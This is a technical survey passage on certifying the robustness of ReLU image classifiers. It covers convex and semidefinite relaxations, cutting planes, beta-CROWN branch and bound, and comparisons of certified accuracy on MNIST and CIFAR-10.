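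In the example, the triangle program's solution is $\tilde x = (1,0)$ with $z_1 = z_2 = 1.5$. For the first unit, $\tilde x_1$ has covered its whole range and $\tilde x_2$ half of it, so $I$ contains the second input and $h$ is the first. The resulting inequality is $z_1 \le \tilde x_2 + 1$. The solution violates it because the right side equals 1. The same steps give $z_2 \le 1 - \tilde x_2$ for the second unit, and one round of adding inequalities to the program makes the bound exact.

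The improvement can be large for wide units, since the gap between the triangle and the hull at a single point can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on these inequalities. OptC2V adds them to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them in backward passes. The team reports that FastC2V certified more images than solving the triangle program exactly did.

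### Multipliers only where they are needed

The dual of the tighter program has a multiplier for each inequality, far too many to store. The Active Set solver of De Palma and colleagues starts from the dual of the ordinary relaxation and treats every other multiplier as zero. It maximizes the dual's inner problem over $x$ and $z$ at the current multipliers and, for each unit, adds a multiplier for the inequality that the solution violates most. It then continues with subgradient steps on the enlarged set of multipliers. The bound is valid throughout because zero is feasible for every omitted multiplier.

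Memory use increases with the size of the active set. De Palma and colleagues' other solver, Saddle Point, needs memory only in proportion to the network's size, but it may have to restrict the multipliers and lose some tightness. They report that both solvers found better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time.

De Palma and colleagues also corrected a weakness of the hull. It allows a unit's inputs to take any values in their box, but a verifier may have a smaller range for their weighted sum. If a second-layer unit in the example received $z_1 + z_2$, the separate intervals would allow values up to 4, although a backward pass proves a limit of 3. Without that limit, the new program can be looser than the triangle relaxation, so they include the constraints of both.

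### Groups of neurons and general cuts

Other verifiers add inequalities that link several neurons in one layer. kPoly, from 2019, derives joint constraints for small groups of unstable neurons and passes them to a linear programming solver. PRIMA later tightened these constraints. In the example, grouping both units yields $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ directly if the verifier is given the constraint $|\hat z_1| + |\hat z_2| \le 2$. Grouping the units gains nothing if the verifier is given only that each input lies between $-2$ and 2.

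All these inequalities are cutting planes, or cuts: they remove points from the relaxation but none that the network can produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, showed how a backward pass can use any cut of the form

$$\sum_i \big( h_i^\top \hat z_i + g_i^\top z_i + q_i^\top a_i \big) \le d ,$$

where $a_i$ contains the 0-or-1 variables that record the units' phases in the mixed-integer program. Their method is called GCP-CROWN.

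Give the cut a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. For any values the network can produce, the left side is at most $d$, so

$$m \;\le\; m + \beta\Big( d - \sum_i \big( h_i^\top \hat z_i + g_i^\top z_i + q_i^\top a_i \big) \Big) .$$

A backward pass can bound the right-hand side. Compared with Wong and Kolter's pass, it adds $\beta d$ to the bound, subtracts $\beta g_i$ from the multipliers $\hat\nu_i$ of the units' outputs, and subtracts $\beta h_i$ from the multipliers $\nu_i$ of their inputs.

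The variable $a$ requires one more step. At an unstable unit with $\hat\nu \ge 0$, the pass must bound $\hat\nu z - \beta q a$, where $z \le ua$ and $z \le \hat z - \ell(1-a)$. If $\beta q$ lies between $\ell\hat\nu$ and $u\hat\nu$, the largest value occurs where the two limits on $z$ meet, at $a = (\hat z - \ell)/(u - \ell)$. This gives

$$\hat\nu z - \beta q a \;\le\; \frac{u\hat\nu - \beta q}{u - \ell}\,(\hat z - \ell) ,$$

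which for $\beta = 0$ is the upper edge of the triangle.

In the example, the cut $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ gets a multiplier $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Each unit's output multiplier falls from 1 to $1 - \beta$, so the old bound of 3 shrinks to $3(1-\beta)$, and the cut adds $2\beta$. The new bound on $z_1 + z_2$ is $3 - \beta$. The best bound is 2, at $\beta = 1$, but $\beta = 0.4$ is enough to certify the input, since $2.6 - 2.7 = -0.1$.

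Zhang and colleagues obtain their cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver with its own branching turned off. The solver runs on the CPU while a GPU computes the bounds, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. Because these cuts can involve neurons from any layer, they can express dependencies that kPoly and PRIMA miss.

### Fixing the sign of a neuron

A verifier can also split an unstable neuron into two cases, $\hat z \ge 0$ and $\hat z \le 0$. In each case the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation, but the sign condition becomes a new constraint on the inputs. Earlier backward passes did not include this constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave it a multiplier in *Beta-CROWN*.

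Let $\beta \ge 0$. In the case $\hat z \ge 0$, adding $\beta\hat z$ to the margin cannot lower it, and in the case $\hat z \le 0$ the same is true of $-\beta\hat z$. The backward pass therefore changes only at the split unit:

| Case | Output of the unit | Multiplier passed back |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat z \ge 0$ | $z = \hat z$ | $\nu = \hat\nu + \beta$ |
| $\hat z \le 0$ | $z = 0$ | $\nu = -\beta$ |

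Suppose we want to bound $z_2 - z_1$ in the two-neuron network for the case $\hat z_1 \ge 0$. Here $z_1 = \tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2$, and the second unit's triangle gives $z_2 \le \tfrac12(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2) + 1$. With $\beta = 0$, the upper bound is

$$-\tfrac12\tilde x_1 - \tfrac32\tilde x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3 ,$$

but it reaches 3 only at $(-1,-1)$, which does not belong to this case. Shrinking the intervals of the two inputs would not exclude that point, because both inputs can still take every value from $-1$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the first unit's multiplier is $-1 + 1 = 0$, and the bound becomes $\tfrac12(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2) + 1 \le 2$. This is exact, since $z_2 - z_1 = 2$ at $(1,-1)$.

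The remaining unstable neurons still have free slopes $\alpha$ for their lower lines. An earlier method, $\alpha$-CROWN, improves these slopes by gradient steps instead of fixing them by a formula, and $\beta$-CROWN optimizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. Wang and colleagues maximize a lower bound by gradient ascent, which is equivalent to minimizing the upper bound used here. If the limits $\ell$ and $u$ of the hidden units stay fixed, the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the exact optimum of the triangle program with the sign constraints. The verifier can also optimize those limits with further sets of multipliers, and can then find a tighter bound than that program gives. This larger problem is not convex, but any values the optimization reaches give a valid bound.

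### Branching until every case is decided

Branch and bound repeats the splitting. It bounds the margin in each case, drops the cases with a negative bound and splits another unstable neuron in the rest. For the original margin $z_1 + z_2 - 2.7$, it proceeds as follows:

| Case | Bound on $z_1 + z_2$ | Bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | +0.3 | split |
| $\hat z_1 \le 0$ | 2 | −0.7 | certified |
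| $\hat z_1 \ge 0$ | 3 | +0.3 | split |
| $\hat z_1 \ge 0$, $\hat z_2 \le 0$ | 2 | −0.7 | certified |
| $\hat z_1 \ge 0$, $\hat z_2 \ge 0$ | 2 | −0.7 | certified |

In the case $\hat z_1 \ge 0$, the linear bound is $\tfrac32\tilde x_1 + \tfrac12\tilde x_2 + 1$, which is largest at $(1,1)$. This point satisfies the sign constraint, so no value of $\beta$ can lower the bound and the verifier has to split again.

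Splitting restores exactness because once every phase is fixed, the problem is a linear program with no relaxation. Some combinations of signs contain no input, and for these, suitable multipliers push the upper bound towards minus infinity, which shows that the case is empty. A backward pass without $\beta$ cannot detect empty cases, so branch and bound built on it needs a linear programming solver to be complete.

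In the worst case, $n$ unstable neurons still require $2^n$ cases. On one of the MNIST networks in the section on semidefinite bounds, a typical image left about 375 neurons unstable, which would allow about $10^{113}$ cases. The method is practical only when most branches end early. Verifiers therefore try to choose effective splits, for example by estimating how much each candidate would improve the bound and testing the most promising ones with quick backward passes. If time runs out, the largest upper bound among the remaining cases is still a valid bound on the margin.

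### Tighter bounds or more cases

Wang and colleagues compared $\beta$-CROWN with verifiers that use tighter relaxations. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method certified, and the last column gives the percentage that withstood an attack.

| Network | CROWN | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | $\beta$-CROWN | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
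| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 25.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 45.9 | not run | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |

Joint constraints overcome the single-neuron barrier, but computing many quick bounds on separate cases does better. On the small convolutional MNIST network, $\beta$-CROWN took 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA. The comparison is less clear for the fully connected networks, because $\beta$-CROWN spent most of its time using a mixed-integer solver to bound some of the hidden units.

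Results on the oval20 benchmark show how tighter bounds and splitting work together. The benchmark contains 100 verification problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The figures below are for the base network, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Method for the bounds | Average time | Average number of branches | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
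| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Active Set | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| $\beta$-CROWN, same branching rule as above | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| $\beta$-CROWN, better branching rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN, better branching rule | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The linear programming solver took over two seconds per branch, while $\beta$-CROWN took about half a millisecond on a GPU. Cuts then reduced the number of branches by a factor of 80 without making each bound slow to compute. Most of the drop in average time from 118 to 4 seconds comes from three problems that reached the one-hour limit under $\beta$-CROWN and account for 108 seconds of its average.

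Zhang and colleagues report a similar improvement on the harder oval21 benchmark. An attack failed on 27 of the 30 problems, and GCP-CROWN verified at least 22 of these, compared with 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition. Even with cuts, a gap remained on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where GCP-CROWN certified 48.5% of images at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, although 65% withstood the attack.

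### Functions that a relaxation cannot bound exactly

Training can adapt a network to a relaxation, but for some functions there may be no set of weights that gives exact bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which continuous piecewise linear functions a finite ReLU network can represent so that its computed output bounds are exact on every input box.

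For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic can be exact for every monotone function but not for some convex ones, such as $|x|$. The triangle relaxation can be exact for every monotone and every convex function. A relaxation that takes the hull of a whole layer can be exact for every piecewise linear function, using a single hidden layer.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the two-variable function $\max(x,y)$, whatever its depth or width, has exact triangle-relaxation bounds on every box. The obvious network is $y + \max(x - y, 0)$. On the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives $\max(x-y,0) \le \tfrac12(x - y) + \tfrac12$, so the output bound is $\tfrac12(x + y + 1)$, which is 1.5 at $(1,1)$ although the true maximum is 1. For an arbitrary network that computes $\max(x,y)$, they find a small box on the diagonal where every ReLU stays active,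 stays inactive, or switches exactly at $x = y$. On that box, the network's triangle bounds are no tighter than those of a one-layer network like the one above.

The theorem excludes only exact bounds. Baader and others had already shown that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any chosen error, there is a finite network whose interval bounds are within that error of the function's true bounds. The theorem also doesn't apply to the hull of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. On the unit square, that hull gives $\max(x-y,0) \le 1 - y$ and therefore the exact bound of 1.

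Relaxing all the neurons in a layer jointly still leaves a gap in deeper networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the tightest relaxation that takes the convex hull of each layer separately. For any convex polytope of inputs and any number $T$, they construct a ReLU network for which the relaxation's upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at least $T$.

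Their introductory example has inputs in $[-1,1]^2$ and two hidden units,

$$u_1 = \max(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad u_2 = \max(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5,\, 0) ,$$

and later layers compute $f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The network can produce $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but not their midpoint $(1,1)$, where $f = 0$. The true minimum of $f$ is 1. The hull of the first layer includes the midpoint, and constraints on later layers cannot remove it. If the margin were $0.5 - f$, its true maximum would be $-0.5$, but the relaxation would allow $+0.5$.

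Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to networks with sigmoid or tanh units. They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, which is not true of triangle relaxations. A given network can be converted into such a network by adding polynomially many neurons. Dividing the input set into convex pieces, as splits on first-layer neurons do, also makes the bounds exact, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than triangle relaxations.

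### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The program $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN includes the backward passes with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and cuts. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021, 2022 and 2025. In 2022 it verified 25 of 30 new oval21 problems. The runner-up, which combines PRIMA's constraints with branch and bound, verified 19.

Recent extensions reuse results from earlier in the search. BICCOS (2024), for example, infers cuts from cases that branch and bound has already decided. If the verifier has proved that no error occurs with two particular neurons both active, it can add the cut $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ to exclude that combination from the rest of the search.

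*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), part of the 2025 winner, uses linear bounds to discard parts of the input set that are already safe or irrelevant to a case. In the two-neuron example, the backward pass gives the margin bound $\tilde x_1 - 0.7$, so every input with $\tilde x_1 < 0.7$ is safe. For the remaining inputs, both hidden units receive values between $-0.3$ and 2 instead of $-2$ and 2. With these intervals, the triangles give $z_1 + z_2 \le 2.27$, which certifies the input without a split or cut.

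These methods do much worse on Euclidean balls. A backward pass handles the input ball itself exactly, through the dual norm, but it relaxes the ReLUs as if the inputs to a layer's units could vary independently within their intervals, which together form a box. If the true values filled a ball in 100 dimensions, the corners of the box would be 10 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the ball's shape. A linear layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, while the new method keeps the tilted one and optimizes the linear bounds over it. It also works with branch and bound, where each split adds a multiplier $\beta$ as before.

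The table gives the percentage of images certified within a given Euclidean radius. Methods that split cases had 150 seconds per problem.

| Network and radius | $\beta$-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with splits | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
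| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

On these networks, inferred cuts add one percentage point to $\beta$-CROWN, while the affine-image method adds 27 to 88 points before any splitting. Chiu and colleagues did not test GCP-CROWN because its mixed-integer solver does not produce suitable cuts for Euclidean balls.

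According to Chiu and colleagues, bound propagation can handle networks with millions of neurons. However, its bounds are not always tight enough to certify anything. On the four networks in the table, $\alpha$-CROWN takes less than three seconds per image but certifies at most 5% of the images. Larger perturbations also make splitting harder because they leave more neurons unstable. All the certification rates in this section are for networks that classify small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

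## 2020 to 2026: when semidefinite bounds are exact, and how far they scale

Unlike branch and bound, a semidefinite relaxation can be exact without dividing the problem into cases, provided its solution has rank one. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when this happens for the problem of finding the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the output within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target $t$. The ordinary attack problem, in which the output only has to cross the boundary between two classes, is the limiting case as the ball around the target becomes infinitely large.

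### Projection onto a hyperbola

For a single neuron with clean input $x$, the problem is

$$\min_{\tilde x} |\tilde x - x| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\max(\tilde x, 0) - t| \le \rho .$$

The relaxation gives a lower bound on this distance, so no smaller change can reach the target. As in the activation relaxation of 2018, it replaces $\tilde x$ by a vector $\vec x$ and the number 1 by a unit vector $e$. The neuron's output becomes a vector inside the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. Some point in that sphere lies within $\rho$ of the target $te$ only if

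$$\|\vec x - 2te\| - \|\vec x\| \le 2\rho .$$

For $t > \rho$, the boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola with foci at the origin and at $2te$. The relaxation therefore projects the clean input, the point $xe$, onto a nonconvex region. If $x < t - \rho$, the true answer is the tip of the branch, $(t-\rho)e$. The tip is the unique nearest point if its distance from $xe$ is less than its radius of curvature, which works out to

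$$t - x < \frac{t^2}{\rho} .$$

Otherwise the relaxation is loose.

Let the target be $t = 1$ and the clean input be $x = -1$. With $\rho = 0.4$, the input has to rise to 0.6, and the relaxation gives the exact change of 1.6. With $\rho = 0.8$, the required change is 1.2, but the relaxation gives 1.04. Its solution has a neuron with input $-0.28$ and output 0.24, whereas a ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input. For this clean input, the relaxation is loose when $0.5 \le \rho < 1$. When $\rho \ge 1$, the clean input already meets the target.

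When the tip is the unique nearest point, the solution matrix has rank one and factors as $gg^\top$ with $g = (1, \tilde x, z)$. Here $\tilde x$ is an actual input, $z$ is the neuron's output for it, and its distance from $x$ equals the lower bound. The same computation therefore proves that no smaller change works and finds a change that does. Uniqueness matters because an interior-point solver converges to a solution of the highest possible rank, so it would normally miss a rank-one solution if there were others.

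### One layer and several layers

For a hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if

$$\rho < \frac{t_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|Wx - t\|_\infty < \frac{t_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent and every target entry is positive, both conditions hold for any small enough $\rho$. The relaxation is also exact if the clean input already meets the target.

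A ReLU layer's outputs for a real image usually include zeros, and the small-radius condition does not cover such targets. Zhang tested the relaxation on 1,000 MNIST images, using the network's output for a different image as each target. The relaxation still found rank-one solutions 100% of the time for the first layer of a convolutional network, but 0% of the time for two or more layers.

The smallest example of the difficulty is the network $\max(\max(\tilde x, 0), 0)$, which computes the same function as a single ReLU. In the one-layer relaxation, the output vector must lie in a ball around $te$, and the shortest vector in that ball points along $e$. With two layers, the first layer's output must lie in the region bounded by the hyperbola. Some vectors there are only slightly longer and point at an angle to $e$, which can bring the input vector closer to $xe$. For $t = 1$, $x = -1$ and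 $\rho = 0.4$, the second ReLU lowers the bound from 1.6 to 1.43. With two layers, the bound for this input is loose for every $\rho$ below 1.

Zhang's relaxation leaves out the limits on hidden units that other versions use, so it may be looser. Even a loose solution can supply an attack, since a network with one layer of 50 units misclassified the inputs that Zhang read off the loose solutions.

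### Eigenvectors instead of a stored matrix

An inexact bound can still certify an image if it has the right sign. The obstacle is then the size of the program, because an interior-point solver needs memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of units, or about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* avoids this memory requirement with SDP-FO, a solver that works only on the dual.

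SDP-FO rescales the interval of each of the $N$ inputs and hidden units to $[-1,1]$ and collects their values, with a leading 1, in a vector $v$. With multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ on the constraints of the activation relaxation, the Lagrangian has the form $q(\lambda) + \tfrac12 v^\top M(\lambda)v$. No entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so for every $\kappa \ge 0$ (now a vector with one entry for each entry of $v$)

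$$\text{margin} \;\le\; q(\lambda) + \tfrac12\Big[ \sum_i \kappa_i + (N+1)\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M(\lambda) - \mathrm{diag}(\kappa)\big) \Big] .$$

This extends the eigenvalue bound of the gradient relaxation to all layers. The best multipliers give the optimum of the activation relaxation, and any others still give a valid bound.

The solver never stores $M$. It approximates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of $M$ with vectors, so memory grows in proportion to $N$. Each product takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. Because the approximate eigenvalue can be too low, the final bound uses an exact eigendecomposition, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos estimate.

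The table gives percentages of 500 test images. Nobody had trained these networks to be easy to verify.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Withstood PGD | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
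| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

The first network also appeared in the 2018 experiments, where the activation relaxation left 18% of images uncertified. SDP-FO left 9% uncertified, on a smaller sample. The improvement comes from better limits on the hidden units, which SDP-FO took from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. On identical problems, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly worse than an interior-point solver's.

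SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per problem on the fully connected networks and up to three hours on the convolutional ones, using one GPU. Its bounds were looser on larger networks, even though its memory use was linear. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack was 13 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 31 on the larger one, and it kept growing with network size in preliminary tests.

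SDP-FO also handles quadratic requirements, which linear programs cannot express directly. One test used a decoder, a network that turns a short code into an image, and required the image's squared error to stay below a threshold. SDP-FO certified this for code perturbations about 50 times as large as those interval arithmetic could certify.

### A nonconvex search with a dual check

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, shrink the primal problem instead. They write the matrix as $P = UU^\top$, where each row of $U$ is an $r$-dimensional vector representing one quantity. Setting $r = 1$ gives the original attack problem, and setting $r$ to the number of rows of $P$ gives the full relaxation. In their experiments $r$ never had to exceed 10, so the number of variables grew roughly in proportion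 to the number of units.

For small $r$ the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may stop at a local optimum. The margin it finds there may be lower than the true worst case, so it proves nothing. Chiu and Zhang use the solver's multipliers instead. The dual is the same for every $r$, so any multipliers $y$ of the correct sign give

$$\text{margin} \;\le\; d(y) + R^2 \max\{0,\, -\lambda_{\min}(S(y))\} ,$$

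where $d$ is the dual objective, the matrix $S(y)$ is linear in the multipliers, and $R^2$ is an upper limit on the sum of the diagonal entries of $P$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is close to zero, the bound nearly equals the margin that the solver found, and both are close to the optimum of the full relaxation. If it is clearly negative, its eigenvector shows how to improve the solution. The method adds a column to $U$, moves in that direction and runs the solver again.

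A guarantee that this search succeeds can require $r$ to grow like the square root of the number of units, and it assumes that no ReLU input is exactly zero at the solution. The certificate is valid without either condition.

The tests used three of the MNIST networks on which Salman and colleagues had measured the convex relaxation barrier. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 for Euclidean balls, and the average time per image.

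| Training | Radius | Withstood PGD | Low-rank method | $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN | Optimal linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| on the dual bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
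| ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

At radius 1.0, the low-rank method left 12 images undecided on the adversarially trained network, compared with 565 for the optimal linear program. These results used bounds on the hidden units computed with linear programs. Without those bounds, the low-rank method still certified 757 images on that network, taking 28 seconds per image.

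### One multiplier for a Euclidean ball

*SDP-CROWN* brings some of this tightness to backward passes. At each ReLU layer, such a pass needs a bound of the form $\hat\nu^\top\max(\hat z,0) \le \nu^\top\hat z + h$. If $\hat z$ lies in a ball with centre $\mu$ and radius $\rho$, the triangle relaxation chooses an $h$ that is valid on the whole surrounding box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes $\nu$ and computes a constant for the ball itself. It puts a single weight $\lambda > 0$ on the ball constraint, after which the maximization splits into one small problem per unit:

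$$h = \frac12\Big[ \lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\mu\|_2^2\big) + \frac1\lambda \sum_i \max\{\hat\nu_i - \nu_i + \lambda\mu_i,\; \nu_i - \lambda\mu_i,\; 0\}^2 \Big] .$$

The published derivation starts from a semidefinite relaxation, but weak duality also gives the formula directly. For $\mu = 0$, the best $\lambda$ gives $\rho$ times the Euclidean length of the vector with entries $\max\{\hat\nu_i - \nu_i, \nu_i, 0\}$, which is the smallest valid constant. The triangle relaxation with the usual slopes gives $\rho$ times the sum of the same entries. For $n$ units, the sum can be $\sqrt n$ times the Euclidean length.

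If the box in the two-neuron example is replaced with a Euclidean ball of radius 1, the two hidden inputs, $\tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2$ and $\tilde x_1 - \tilde x_2$, fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. The triangles give $z_1 + z_2 \le \tilde x_1 + \sqrt2$, which is at most about 2.41. The new constant gives $z_1 + z_2 \le \tilde x_1 + 1$, which is at most 2, the true maximum.

The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs on the order of $n^2$. The table gives percentages of 200 images and the average time per image. The last column uses a much simpler bound, the product of the layers' largest singular values, which limits how fast the scores can change. Its times are totals for computing that product.

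| Network | Radius | Withstood PGD | SDP-CROWN | $\beta$-CROWN | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 36 (302 s) | 29 (0.02 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | 16 (257 s) | 77.5 (0.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 (16 s) | 3 (193 s) | 33 (0.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 5 (289 s) | 47.5 (1.2 s) |

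The last network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for earlier semidefinite methods. On the first network, the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang certified 53% of the images, nearly all of those that withstood the attack, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

All these networks were trained to keep the product of layer norms small, which helps explain why even that crude bound beats $\beta$-CROWN on three of them. SDP-CROWN certified between 9% and 42% in the previous section's comparison, which used networks with ordinary or adversarial training.

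### Deep relaxations without an interior

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) describe an obstacle besides size: the relaxation can fail Slater's condition. The condition requires a strictly feasible matrix, one that satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. If the constraints force even one hidden unit's output vector to zero, every feasible $P$ has a zero on its diagonal and therefore a zero eigenvalue.

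They tested for strict feasibility by computing how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. Their networks had 20 units per layer and classified MNIST images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels.

| Layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue (average) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2\cdot10^{-5}$ | 98% |
| 4 | $2\cdot10^{-6}$ | 98% |
| 8 | $4\cdot10^{-9}$ | 98% |
| 10 | zero, within rounding error | 18% |
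| 16 | zero, within rounding error | 0% |

The solver used 512-bit numbers, so ordinary double precision would probably fail earlier. Networks with 100 units per layer and two to nine layers also had values at or near zero, however they were trained.

Ueda and colleagues warn that strong duality may then fail, but in exact arithmetic it holds here, because the feasible matrices are bounded, which is enough to make the two optimal values equal. The dual may still have no optimal solution, as in the earlier example of the set $z^2 \le 0$, where the multiplier must grow without limit. This makes solvers unstable, but a bound from checked multipliers remains valid. The low-rank method gave nearly complete answers on networks with two layers of 100 units.

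Five modifications of the relaxation solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not, accounting for 41% of the total. Ueda and colleagues found that the ReLU equation and the upper limits on hidden units affect strict feasibility most, and concluded that the limits do more harm than good. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence on tightness, because the activation relaxation did badly without these limits in the 2018 experiments and much of SDP-FO's accuracy came from better limits.

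### All classes in one program

A verifier usually solves a separate semidefinite program for each wrong class, which means 999 programs per image for a dataset with 1,000 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them. They give each wrong class $j$ a variable $\beta_j$ that is 0 or 1, require the $\beta_j$ to sum to 1, and maximize

$$\sum_{j \ne y} \beta_j f_j(\tilde x) - f_y(\tilde x) .$$

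The best choice sets $\beta_j = 1$ for the most dangerous class, so the optimum equals the largest of the separate worst margins.

This equality holds for the exact problem, but in the semidefinite relaxation the $\beta_j$ can be fractions, so the combined bound may be looser than the separate ones. Boyer and colleagues counter this by adding inequalities on the products of $\beta_j$ and the scores. They also drop any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong class, and remove stable neurons from the matrix.

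### Second-order cones and cascades

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, look for a compromise between linear and semidefinite programs. They start from the triangle relaxation and add variables for selected products, such as $\eta$ for an input $x_i$ times a hidden output $z_j$. Four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope, bound $\eta$ using the intervals of its two factors. With $\xi \ge x_i^2$ and $\zeta \ge z_j^2$, they also require

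$$\eta^2 \le \xi\zeta .$$

This makes one two-by-two block of the matrix positive semidefinite, a condition that a second-order cone can express. The ReLU equation relates $\zeta$ to a weighted sum of the products $\eta$. An interval bounds the products that the program leaves out.

In the original two-neuron example, adding all four products of an input and a hidden output lowers the bound on $z_1 + z_2$ from 3 to $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83. This is still slightly too high to certify the input, which requires a bound below 2.7. The semidefinite bound, 2.41, is low enough.

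With the same limits on every variable, the new bound is at least as tight as the linear one. It is never tighter than the semidefinite bound if the semidefinite program keeps the same linear constraints. The 2018 relaxation lacks one of these constraints, the triangle's upper edge. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Maleki and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than with the linear program and results competitive with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, their verifier was orders of magnitude faster than the semidefinite one.

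They also propose CORE, which tries the fastest verifier first for each wrong class and moves to a slower one only if that class remains uncertified. On the same MNIST network, versions of CORE matched the certified accuracy of the semidefinite verifier and cut the average time by up to 86%.

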